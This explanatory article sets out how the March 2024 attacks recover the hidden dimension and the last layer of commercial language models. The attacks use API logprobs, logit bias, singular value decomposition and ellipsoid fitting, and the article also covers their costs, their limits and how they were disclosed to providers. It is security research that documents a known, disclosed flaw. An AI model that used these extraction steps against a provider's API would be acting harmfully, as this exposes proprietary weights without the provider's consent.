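# Recovering the final layer and hidden dimension of commercial language models through their APIs

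## How a language model scores the next word and what an API reveals

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to the company's servers, which send back a continuation. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network, stay on those servers. Most companies also keep the shape of the network secret. In March 2024 two research groups showed that ordinary API access revealed some of this information. They sent many cheap queries and used linear algebra on the answers to measure or estimate the width of commercial models. One group also recovered the whole last layer of two small commercial models, up to a change of coordinates.

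The method uses only the last step of a prediction, which is also the simplest one.

### One prediction, step by step

Language models work on tokens rather than words. A token is a common string of characters, such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can output, and v is the size of that list. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Newer models often have 100,000 or more.

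Suppose a user sends the prompt "The city of Paris is". The server splits it into tokens, and a stack of layers (a transformer, in nearly all current models) turns those tokens into a list of d numbers. This list is the hidden vector, h, and its length d is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer receives only h, so h must contain all the information from the earlier layers that is used to predict the next token.

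The last layer is a table of weights called the output projection matrix, W, with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the network multiplies each entry of that token's row by the matching entry of h and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit. Doing this for every row at once is a matrix multiplication,

z = Wh,

and it yields v logits: one for "the", one for "known", one for "accordion", and so on through the vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier token. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

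p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_v))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

With d = 4,096 and v = 100,000, W holds about 410 million numbers, roughly 6% of a model with 7 billion parameters (weights). That share varies widely between models and is nearly a third in the smallest GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models with public weights, lists the same width and vocabulary size for both, so their last layers are the same size even though the rest of the network differs in size more than fivefold.

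| Model | d | v | Numbers in W | All parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 768 | 50,257 | 39 million | 124 million | 31% |
| Illustrative 7-billion model | 4,096 | 100,000 | 410 million | 7 billion | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 579 million | 20.9 billion | 2.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 579 million | 116.8 billion | 0.5% |

So an outsider who recovers W from a very large model has recovered hundreds of millions of weights, but these are only a tiny fraction of the network.

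### Why probabilities do not fix the logits

Softmax gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit, so the probabilities alone don't reveal that constant, and every attack on the last layer has to account for this. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "the", "known" and "accordion", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 5 to every logit, giving 7, 6 and 5, multiplies each exponential and their sum by about 148. This factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change.

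Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, whatever the constant and however many tokens there are. This property is called shift invariance. Because of it, an observer who sees only probabilities can learn the difference between two logits but not their absolute values.

APIs usually report the natural logarithm of a probability, the logprob, because many probabilities are too small to write conveniently. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

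log p_i = z_i − log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_v)),

and the second term is the same for every token. Logprobs are therefore just the logits with one unknown constant subtracted. In the example they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the logits 2, 1 and 0 less 2.41. The gaps of exactly 1 survive. This is very convenient for anyone who wants to do linear algebra on a model's outputs, since the exponentials have dropped out of everything except that one constant.

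### What an API returns and accepts

Every API returns text, and many also return top-k logprobs, which are the k most likely tokens at each position with their logprobs. OpenAI's API accepts values of k from 0 to 20, although support for individual parameters varies by model (*Create chat completion*, OpenAI API reference). No major provider returns all v logprobs. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, suggest that this is mainly because the full list is so large, at about 100,000 numbers per token of text, and may also be to prevent abuse.

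Users can also adjust how the software picks a token. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest probability. The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The University of Washington lecture slides *Large Language Models* show greedy decoding continuing the Paris prompt with "the capital of France" and unrestricted sampling continuing it with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

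Temperature, written τ, moves the output between these extremes. The software divides every logit by τ before applying softmax. At τ = 2, the three logits above become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities flatten to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. As τ approaches 0, the top token gets nearly all the probability, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. OpenAI's API accepts values from 0 to 2.

The parameter that mattered most in 2024 was logit bias. A user chooses some tokens and gives a number for each, and the software adds those numbers to the tokens' logits before it picks the next token. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and in early 2024 a single request could carry biases for up to 300 tokens. Developers ordinarily use a bias of −100 to in effect ban a token, such as a word they want to keep out of the answers, and a bias of 100 to in effect force one.

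But logit bias also lets a user choose which tokens reach the top of the list. In the example, adding 5 to the logit of "accordion" raises its probability from 9.0% to 93.6%. In a real model, a large enough bias moves even an obscure token into the top k, so the API returns its logprob, which would otherwise be hidden. The user knows the size of the bias and can subtract it. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers the full list of scores, up to the usual constant.

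### Rank and singular values

Someone who has collected the full list of scores for each of many prompts can make each list a column of a matrix. The matrix's rank measures how much variety the lists contain. It is the size of the largest set of columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others.

The four columns (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 5) have rank 2. The third is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is three times the first plus twice the second, so the first two are enough to build all four. As points in three-dimensional space, all four lie on one plane through the origin.

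With thousands of columns, nobody can spot such relations by eye, and measurement error will put a column that should be an exact mixture of others slightly off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) handles both problems. It is a standard way of factoring a matrix that finds perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least important, and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the columns spread in that direction. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. For the four columns above, the singular values are 6.85, 1.04 and 0, so the rank is 2. If bad rounding had made the third value, say, 0.01 instead of 0, an analyst would still see a sharp drop after the second value and conclude that the rank is 2.

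If a language model's logits for many prompts are collected in a matrix, its singular values should drop sharply after about the first d, where d is the model's hidden dimension. The logits are the final-layer matrix W times a vector of length d, so the v scores can vary in at most d independent directions, however many prompts a user tries. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

### Why providers keep the architecture secret

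OpenAI described the architecture of GPT-3 in a research paper. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the architecture, including the model's size, along with the hardware, the training compute and the way it built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". OpenAI has since documented its commercial models piecemeal in system cards, launch posts and model pages, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts. The gpt-oss models are an exception, since anyone can download them. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, observe that most commercial providers still do not publish such details.

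The competitive reason is that training is expensive, and design choices are part of what a company has paid for. OpenAI did not explain the safety reason in any detail. Security researchers have more specific concerns. They worry that someone who has a model's weights can more easily construct inputs that make it fail, and that weights can contain traces of private training data.

The hidden dimension alone reveals fairly little about a model, though it hints at the model's size. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) includes a table of open models that lists a hidden dimension of 4,096 for both Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, and 8,192 for Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. But models with the same hidden dimension can differ widely in size. Mixtral 8×7B also has a hidden dimension of 4,096 but contains 46.7 billion parameters, because it is a mixture-of-experts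 model, which keeps many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token.

### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

For years before 2024, people had been trying to copy models through APIs, mostly by sending a large number of inputs, recording the answers and training a new model to give the same ones. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) showed that random sequences of words, plus some simple rules for each task, were enough to copy models built on BERT, a language model from Google. Training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" is called distillation. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling one of its models without permission.

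Imitation produces a model that behaves somewhat like the original, but it reveals none of the original's weights, and the copy can have a completely different shape. The 2024 attacks recover a few specific facts about the original network to high precision, but not enough for anyone to run it.

The closest precursor, *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021), describes an attack on a common commercial setup, in which a company adds a private last layer that classifies texts to a public encoder (a network, such as BERT, that turns text into a vector). The attacker can run the public encoder locally to get the hidden vector for any input, and the API returns the logprobs that the private layer produces from the same vector. This gives a system of linear equations in which only the private weights are unknown. If the hidden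 vector has length n, about n + 1 queries are enough in theory to solve for the weights, but the researchers used more to limit rounding errors.

They also had to account for shift invariance. They proved that adding the same row of numbers to every row of the private layer leaves all probabilities unchanged, so no attacker can tell such layers apart. They therefore set the first class's weights to zero and solved for the others relative to it. For BERT-base, which has a hidden dimension of 768, at most 1,536 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on every test input. This result requires the target's encoder to be identical to the public one. If the company had also adjusted the encoder during training, the attacker's hidden vectors were slightly wrong and agreement fell, in some cases steeply.

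A commercial chatbot has no public encoder, so an outsider does not know the hidden vector h for any prompt. However, the rank of its outputs can reveal the hidden dimension d, because it scores 100,000 tokens from a few thousand hidden numbers. A classifier with two or three classes returns only two or three numbers, so the rank of its outputs cannot exceed three and cannot reveal that the layer underneath is 768 wide.

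### The two papers of March 2024

Nicholas Carlini and twelve co-authors, from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, OpenAI and other institutions, used this fact to build an attack. According to their blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had found the basic method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial models. They had a working version in November and warned the affected companies in December. OpenAI gave them permission to test its models, and Google and OpenAI both changed their APIs before the paper came out. The paper, *Stealing part of a production language model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), treats the matter as a security flaw, and much of it concerns the cost of the attack and ways to prevent it.

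Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, reached the same idea independently and collected outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo during February 2024. They, however, were mainly interested in what customers could do with the information, such as checking whether a provider had replaced the model behind an API without saying so. They argued that providers might reasonably leave the leak unfixed, as a feature that helps outsiders hold them to account.

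## Proof that outputs reveal the hidden dimension and the final layer

The attacks of March 2024 use a known limitation of language models to measure their hidden dimension, d. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) asked whether a model that ends in a single matrix W and a softmax can ever match real language exactly. They imagined a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token, where each cell holds the logarithm of the true probability that the token comes next. They then proved the original form of the softmax bottleneck: if d is less than the table's rank minus 1, the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful the layers before W are.

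The "minus 1" comes from shift invariance. The model's logits only have to match the table up to a constant in each row, and adding a constant to each row changes a matrix's rank by at most 1.

Nobody can compute the rank of the true table, because nobody knows the true probabilities of a language. Yang and colleagues hypothesised that the rank is very high, possibly as high as the vocabulary size, because the next word depends on context in many subtle ways. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in international news but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history.

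An outsider who wants to learn d can ignore the true table and measure the rank of the model's own logits instead.

### The rank of the outputs

Suppose a user sends n prompts and somehow obtains all v logits for each. Write the n hidden vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H, which has d rows, and the n lists of logits as the columns of a matrix Q, which has v rows. Each list of logits is W times the matching hidden vector, so

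Q = WH.

Each column of Q is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of the corresponding hidden vector as weights. So at most d columns of Q can be linearly independent, and the rank of Q is at most d. This holds for any choice of prompts and any vocabulary size.

By itself, the rank of Q gives only a lower bound on d, so a measured rank of 2,000 means that d is at least 2,000. Lemma 4.1 of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* shows that the rank equals d when H and W both have rank d. If W has rank d, different hidden vectors always produce different logits, so W keeps independent directions in H independent, and Q has the same rank as H.

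The condition on H fails if the user sends fewer than d prompts, or if the model's hidden vectors never point in some of the d available directions. The condition on W fails if one of its columns is a weighted sum of the others. The researchers considered it very unlikely that a trained model would have unused directions or a redundant column. The only clear exception among the open models they tested was the smallest GPT-2, which noticeably uses only 757 of its 768 directions.

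Nearly all models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer. One common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's d entries, which confines the vectors to d − 1 dimensions. In every model the researchers surveyed, LayerNorm then adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, which shifts the hidden vectors off that smaller space and brings the rank back up to d, so the condition on H still holds. Subtracting one prompt's logits from all the others cancels the bias and lowers the rank by one. With the main alternative, RMSNorm, the rank stays the same after this subtraction because RMSNorm does not subtract the average of the entries. An outsider can therefore use this subtraction to tell which method a model uses.

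### A model with four tokens

A toy model with d = 2 and v = 4 illustrates the whole argument. The table lists the rows of W and the logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | | 1.5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |

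For token 4 and prompt 2, for instance, the logit is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

The third list of logits equals the second minus the first, entry by entry, because the hidden vectors have the same relation and multiplying by W preserves it. Three lists of four numbers could have had rank 3, but these have rank 2, with singular values 8.95, 3.99 and 0. A fourth prompt would not raise the rank, because its two-entry hidden vector would be a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and its logits would be the sum of the first two lists with the same weights. An observer who has seen only the logits can therefore conclude that d is 2.

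### Why logprobs serve as well as logits

The constant that separates logprobs from logits differs from prompt to prompt. In the toy model, the three constants are 3.44, 5.42 and 5.07, so the third list of logprobs no longer equals the second minus the first. Token 1 has logprobs of −2.44, −2.42 and −3.07, and the second minus the first is 0.02, which is 3.09 more than the third. The gap is the same for the other three tokens. The raw logprobs have rank 3, one more than d.

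Subtracting each list's own mean fixes this. The logits become

- (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5) for prompt 1,
- (−0.25, −2.25, 0.75, 1.75) for prompt 2,
- (0.25, −2.75, −0.75, 3.25) for prompt 3,

and the third list is again the second minus the first. Starting from the logprobs gives exactly the same three lists, since a constant that shifts every entry also shifts the mean, and the subtraction removes it.

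In any model, centring the logits has the same effect as subtracting the average row of W from every row of W before multiplying by h. Each centred list is still the product of a matrix with d columns and a vector of length d, so the lists together still have rank at most d. When H and W meet the earlier conditions, the rank falls below d only if some non-zero hidden vector would give every token the same logit.

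Finlayson and colleagues start from probabilities and use a function from the statistics of proportions, the centred log-ratio transform:

clr(p) = log p − (the mean of the entries of log p).

The centred log-ratio transform converts a model's probabilities into centred logits. The model's image is the d-dimensional set of outputs it can produce. Any d linearly independent outputs span the image, so every other output is a weighted sum of them. In the toy model, the image is a plane in four-dimensional space, and the outputs for prompts 1 and 2 are enough to describe it.

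The probabilities also contain the image, although ordinary addition doesn't reveal it. Subtracting logits corresponds to dividing probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Prompt 1 gives the four tokens probabilities of 8.7%, 23.7%, 64.4% and 3.2%, and prompt 2 gives them 8.9%, 1.2%, 24.2% and 65.7%. Dividing the second set by the first and rescaling gives 4.7%, 0.2%, 1.7% and 93.4%, which are the probabilities for prompt 3.

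### Counting the dimensions

The procedure for finding d follows directly:

1. Choose a number of prompts, n, that is larger than d is likely to be.
2. Send n different random prompts and record the logits, or the centred logprobs, for each.
3. Compute the singular values of the resulting matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Divide each singular value by the next one. The position of the largest ratio is the estimate of d.

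The attacker doesn't know d in advance and so has to guess how many prompts, n, to send. If n is too small, all n singular values are substantial and there is no drop, so the attacker knows to send more prompts. Finlayson and colleagues describe a version that adds outputs one at a time until the rank stops growing. They found that about 1,000 outputs beyond d were enough.

The fourth step compares consecutive singular values by ratio rather than difference, because the values that reflect real variation can differ enormously. Take the values 1,000, 400, 3, 2.5, 0.0001 and 0.00009. The largest ratio, 25,000, is between the fourth and the fifth, where the values fall from real variation to rounding error, so the estimated hidden dimension is 4. The largest difference is between the first two, so using differences would give an estimate of 1.

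The attacker doesn't need the whole vocabulary either. Using only some tokens keeps only some rows of W, but the remaining matrix still has d columns. If its rank is still d, as it normally is, the count is the same. In the toy model, the first three tokens are enough. The lists of logits become (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (2, −1, 1), and the third is still the second minus the first. Two tokens are too few, because a rank of 2 would then show only that d is at least 2.

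The number of tokens therefore has to exceed d, but only slightly. With centred logprobs it has to be at least d + 2, because centring always makes one singular value zero and the attacker needs to see a second zero. For a model with d = 4,096 and v = 100,000, using only d + 2 tokens cuts the number of scores to collect from about 410 million to about 17 million, but the attacker learns nothing about the rows of W for the tokens left out.

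### The same decomposition yields the last layer

Singular value decomposition returns more than the singular values. It factors Q into three matrices,

Q = UΣVᵀ.

After the attacker drops the negligible singular values, U has v rows and d perpendicular columns, Σ has the d remaining singular values on its diagonal, and V has n rows and d perpendicular columns. The columns of U and V all have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and multiplying both sides by V on the right gives QV = UΣ. But Q is also WH. Substituting,

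UΣ = W(HV).

The attacker can compute the left side from the outputs alone. The right side is the secret matrix W times G = HV, a d-by-d matrix that the attacker doesn't know. The left side has rank d, so G must also have rank d, which makes it invertible. The method therefore recovers W multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix, which is part (i) of Lemma 4.2 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

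With exact numbers, d independent outputs would be enough to recover W up to multiplication by a d × d matrix, without any decomposition. In the toy model, the logits for prompts 1 and 2 give the four tokens the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). Those rows are W times a matrix G whose columns are the two hidden vectors. Multiplying by G preserves some properties of W. For example, the row for token 3 is still the sum of the rows for tokens 1 and 2. But lengths and angles can change. In W, the rows for tokens 1 and 2 are perpendicular and have length 1, while (1, 3) and (2, 1) are not perpendicular and neither has length 1. The researchers used the decomposition because it combines all n outputs, which makes the result more precise.

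An attacker who has only logprobs recovers W with its average row subtracted from every row, again multiplied by an unknown matrix G. Outputs can never determine G completely, although further constraints can narrow it to a rotation.

So the recovered matrix has the same size as the true final layer and spans the same space, which determines exactly which lists of logits the model can produce. But it doesn't reveal the coordinate system that the rest of the network uses.

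### Whether the bottleneck harms the model

The leak exists only because models end in a narrow matrix. If this bottleneck seriously harmed the model, providers would have a reason besides security to replace it.

Yang and colleagues thought that the softmax bottleneck limited language models, and proposed a replacement called a mixture of softmaxes. The model computes several hidden vectors for each context, turns each into a set of probabilities using the same W, and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of an average is not a linear function, so the logprobs can have a rank far above d. The change lowered the best perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 51.1 to 47.69 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Averaging the hidden vectors instead of the probabilities would not remove the bottleneck, because the average is still a vector of length d.

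Finlayson and Swayamdipta, two of the three researchers behind the University of Southern California attack, had earlier studied the bottleneck as a source of errors in text generation. Software often discards tokens below a probability threshold before sampling. But if the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can keep the good one and discard the bad one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), which they wrote with three others, shows how to use W to identify which tokens may have errors caused by the bottleneck, whatever their relative probabilities.

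More recent results suggest that the bottleneck barely restricts the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough for a model to give the most likely token the right probability, to any desired precision and for any vocabulary size. For example, the rows of W can be placed at different points on a circle. A hidden vector that points at one token's row then scores that token highest, and lengthening the vector from zero raises the token's probability from an equal share towards 100%. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) derive bounds showing that even a randomly chosen W can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the top tokens, and they support the bounds with tests on random and trained matrices. They also bound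 the number of probabilities that any trained W can specify, so a limit remains, but it mostly affects unlikely tokens.

These results show what some matrix could do, but a particular W can still make some outputs impossible. In the toy model, the row for token 1, (1, 0), is exactly halfway between the rows for tokens 2 and 4, so its logit is always the average of theirs, and no prompt can make token 1 the single most likely token. Godey and Artzi cite earlier work that found such problems to be rare in real language models.

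Godey and Artzi study how this affects training. After each prediction, training computes how each of the v logits should have been different and passes this correction, the gradient, back through W to the rest of the network, which reduces it from v numbers to d. They measured how much of the gradient is lost in five families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that the lost part accounts for 95–99% of the gradient's length. Because the lost and surviving parts are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem implies that the surviving part still has about 14–31% of the original length, rather than 1–5%.

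To test whether this hurts, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that were identical except for the last layer, whose rank they limited to values from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss 16 times faster. They also trained models on an artificial language in which every sequence is one random symbol repeated. A model with a width of 576 learned this easily when there were 1,024 symbols but failed when there were 131,072, even though weights that would solve the task exist.

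*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) offers an alternative explanation for both experiments. Limiting the rank of the last layer restricts both the predictions a model can make and the correction it receives. Murugan separated the two effects in a small model, where halving the rank of the correction alone raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the layer itself raised it by 0.180. In the artificial language, a larger vocabulary means that each symbol appears in fewer sequences. With 131,072 symbols, the model saw each one about 300 times, but in only about five separate sequences. Murugan also points out that the part of the gradient that never reaches the earlier layers still trains W.

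I think the criticism of the artificial language only gives us reason to doubt that one test. It doesn't show that the training problem is absent.

 

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026), a follow-up by the original pair, offers somewhat better evidence. They added a second output component that predicts the next token by pointing at an earlier one in the text, which gives the gradient another way into the network. Models with this component learned the artificial language at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, the size at which an ordinary model reached 34% accuracy. Most of the benefit disappeared when they blocked the gradient from the new component to the rest of the network. The component also didn't help models that read text byte by byte, which have no bottleneck because their vocabulary of 257 is smaller than d. But it changes the model's predictions as well as its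 gradient, so the experiments don't fully isolate the cause. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters and Murugan's largest had 2.26 million, so neither side has tested the question at the scale of a leading commercial model.

This copying component would not hide d even if providers adopted it, because it adds probability only to tokens that appear in the prompt. For every other token, the logprob is the ordinary one plus a constant, which centring removes. An attacker could use short prompts, ignore the few tokens they contain, and find the same rank as before. A mixture of softmaxes would be an obstacle, however, because it changes the logprobs of all tokens non-linearly.

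### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that Q is complete and exact, but the outputs an API provides are neither. To compare outputs, the attacker needs scores for the same set of more than d tokens under every prompt, but a list of the top 20 logprobs covers only 20 tokens, which change from prompt to prompt.

The proof assumes exact outputs, but the model's own arithmetic introduces errors. Commercial models may compute with numbers of only 16 or even 8 bits, and the rounding moves each output slightly off the image of the final layer. A matrix of such outputs therefore usually has the highest rank its size allows, and d is visible only as a drop in the singular values. If the model barely uses some directions in its hidden space, the corresponding singular values can be as small as the rounding error, and the estimate of d will be too low.

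Faulty data can make the hidden dimension look larger than it is. The equation Q = WH requires every output to come from the same W, and each output that doesn't, because of a bug or a change of model partway through, can add one to the apparent dimension. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, which would appear to be 4,600 if 504 of the collected outputs were corrupted.

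## Proofs of what outputs cannot reveal

Even a user with exact logits for every possible prompt could not work out W itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* proves this for transformers in part (ii) of Lemma 4.2. For any model, the proof constructs a second one with a different final layer but identical outputs, so no set of queries can distinguish the two.

In the toy model with d = 2 and v = 4, rotating each row of W and each hidden vector by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), leaves every logit the same. The hidden vector for prompt 1, for example, changes from (1, 2) to (−2, 1).

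| Token | Row of W | Rotated row | Logit for prompt 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 0 |

A logit depends only on the length of a row of the final layer W, the length of the hidden vector h, and the angle between them. Rotating both vectors together changes none of these. If R is the rotation matrix, its inverse is Rᵀ, so (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh. This holds for a rotation by any angle, so infinitely many final layers fit the same outputs.

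### Rotating the whole network

The second model also needs earlier layers that produce the rotated hidden vectors. In a transformer, the hidden vector is a running total, known as the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the current token. Each layer then reads the total, computes an update and adds it. To rotate the total, multiply every matrix that writes to it by R, and cancel the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. A layer whose input matrix is M then computes

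(MRᵀ)(Rx) = Mx,

which is what it computed before. It adds a rotated version of its old update to a rotated total, so the total stays rotated all the way to the end. W is simply the last matrix that reads it.

Logprobs and generated text both come from the logits, so they can't distinguish the two models either. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, relies on the same symmetry. It cites an earlier theorem that a transformer with RMSNorm computes exactly the same function after rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream.

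*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, outside degenerate cases, the final hidden vectors of two models with the same behaviour can differ only by an invertible matrix and a constant shift.

### Why normalisation leaves only rotations

In a network without normalisation layers, the same construction works with any invertible matrix in place of R. The matrix can stretch the hidden vectors as well as rotate them, as long as its inverse undoes the stretch wherever a layer reads the total. But nearly all language models normalise the total before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, for example, rescales every vector to the same length.

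Take the vector (3, 4), which has length 5. Normalising it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Rotating by 90 degrees first gives (−4, 3) and then (−0.8, 0.6), which is also the result of normalising first and rotating afterwards. Stretching does not have this property. Doubling the first entry before normalising gives (6, 4) and then (0.83, 0.55), while doubling it afterwards gives (1.2, 0.8). No fixed matrix in the next layer can undo the stretch for every vector, because the normalisation has divided each one by a different amount. Rotations pass through because they preserve length. (So do mirror reflections, which "rotation" includes from here on.)

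The proof also covers real normalisation layers. Most multiply each entry by a learned factor after rescaling, and the second model can compensate for this in the matrices applied to the result. Most also include a small constant, ε, to prevent division by zero. This changes how much the layer rescales a vector, but the amount still depends only on the vector's length. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry before rescaling, so the rotation must keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place or reverse it. With d = 4,096, this still leaves 4,095 dimensions in which to rotate.

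### Fitting an ellipsoid

Singular value decomposition recovers W up to an unknown invertible matrix, but the proof shows only that a rotation must remain unknown. An appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes a method that recovers W up to a rotation by using the normalisation just before the last layer. Normalisation gives the vectors equal length, so they lie on a sphere, and multiplying by W stretches that sphere by different amounts in different directions, producing an ellipsoid. The logits therefore lie on an ellipsoid inside the model's image, and the ellipsoid's shape contains information about W that the image alone does not.

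Suppose the toy model normalises its hidden vectors to length 1, and write x and y for the logits of tokens 3 and 4. Their rows in W are (1, 1) and (2, −1), so x = h₁ + h₂ and y = 2h₁ − h₂. Solving for h₁ and h₂ and substituting into h₁² + h₂² = 1 gives

5x² − 2xy + 2y² = 9.

An outsider who doesn't know W can still find this ellipse from points on it. For example, the outputs (1, 2), (1, −1) and (1.4, 0.4) are enough to fix its three coefficients. From these, the outsider can calculate that the row for token 3 has length √2, the row for token 4 has length √5, and the angle between them is about 72 degrees. Multiplying W by an unknown invertible matrix can change these lengths and angles, but the outsider can recover them from the ellipse. The ellipse doesn't show which way the pair of rows points.

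For a real model, the procedure is:

1. Collect about d²/2 full outputs.
2. Use singular value decomposition to describe each output by d coordinates, x, instead of v logits. This also gives U, the matrix that converts the coordinates back into logits.
3. Find the symmetric matrix A and the centre c for which (x − c)ᵀA(x − c) = 1 holds for every output. Expanding the brackets turns this into a set of linear equations, one per output.
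4. Factor A into MᵀM. Multiplying by M turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere.
5. Compute UM⁻¹, which equals W up to a rotation.

The rotation remains unknown because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. If M satisfies MᵀM = A, so does any rotation of M, and the data cannot distinguish between them. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that every statistic of the logits is identical for all the rotated versions, so recovery up to a rotation is the best possible result from logits alone.

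This table compares the two methods for a model with d = 4,096 and v = 100,000.

| | Linear recovery | Ellipsoid fit |
|---|---|---|
| W is known up to | an invertible matrix | a rotation |
| Full outputs needed | about 4,096 | 8,394,752 |
| Numbers still missing | 16,777,216 | 8,386,560 |
| Missing numbers as a share of W | 4.1% | 2.0% |

An invertible d × d matrix has d² free parameters and a rotation has d(d − 1)/2, so fitting the ellipsoid determines about half of the missing parameters. The small percentages are a little misleading because the missing matrix multiplies every row of W. Even after fitting the ellipsoid, an outsider doesn't know any entry of the original W.

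### The cost of the ellipsoid

The matrix A is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries, and the centre has d more. Each output provides one equation. Solving n equations in n unknowns by standard methods takes time proportional to n³, and n is about d²/2, so the time grows as d⁶. Doubling d multiplies the number of outputs needed by 4 and the solving time by 64. At d = 4,096, storing the equations as 8-byte numbers would take about 560 terabytes.

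Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, also calculated the price of the queries. After collecting d full outputs, which determine the image, an attacker needs only d scores from each further output to calculate the rest. But an API that shows a few logprobs at a time still requires a number of queries proportional to d for each output, so the total grows slightly faster than d³. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, they put the cost at over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with d = 8,192 priced like GPT-4 Turbo. They timed fitting the ellipsoid in 8 to 256 dimensions on 64 CPUs and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they warn readers not to take that extrapolation literally. But they also found that the memory requirements rule out graphics processors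 for large models, and that approximate methods ruined the accuracy. Because of this difficulty, they propose using the ellipsoid as a signature that identifies a model's outputs.

The published tests of the full recovery used tiny models. The 2024 researchers demonstrated it on Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. Finlayson and colleagues used a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. They found that the original fitting method sometimes failed on small models because ε leaves the points slightly inside the ellipsoid rather than on it. The method can fit any surface with a quadratic equation, so these errors can produce one that isn't an ellipsoid. An algorithm that fits only ellipsoids solved this problem. It recovered the centre, the axes and their lengths accurately, although it slightly underestimated the lengths, again because of ε. The effect of ε shrinks as models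 get wider, so at commercial scale the obstacle is cost rather than precision.

### Rounded weights as a possible way around the limit

The proof assumes that the entries of W could be any real numbers, but companies typically quantise large models. A weight stored in 4 or 8 bits can take only 16 or 256 values. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* suggests that this could in principle remove the ambiguity, because most candidate matrices would contain values that the storage format doesn't allow.

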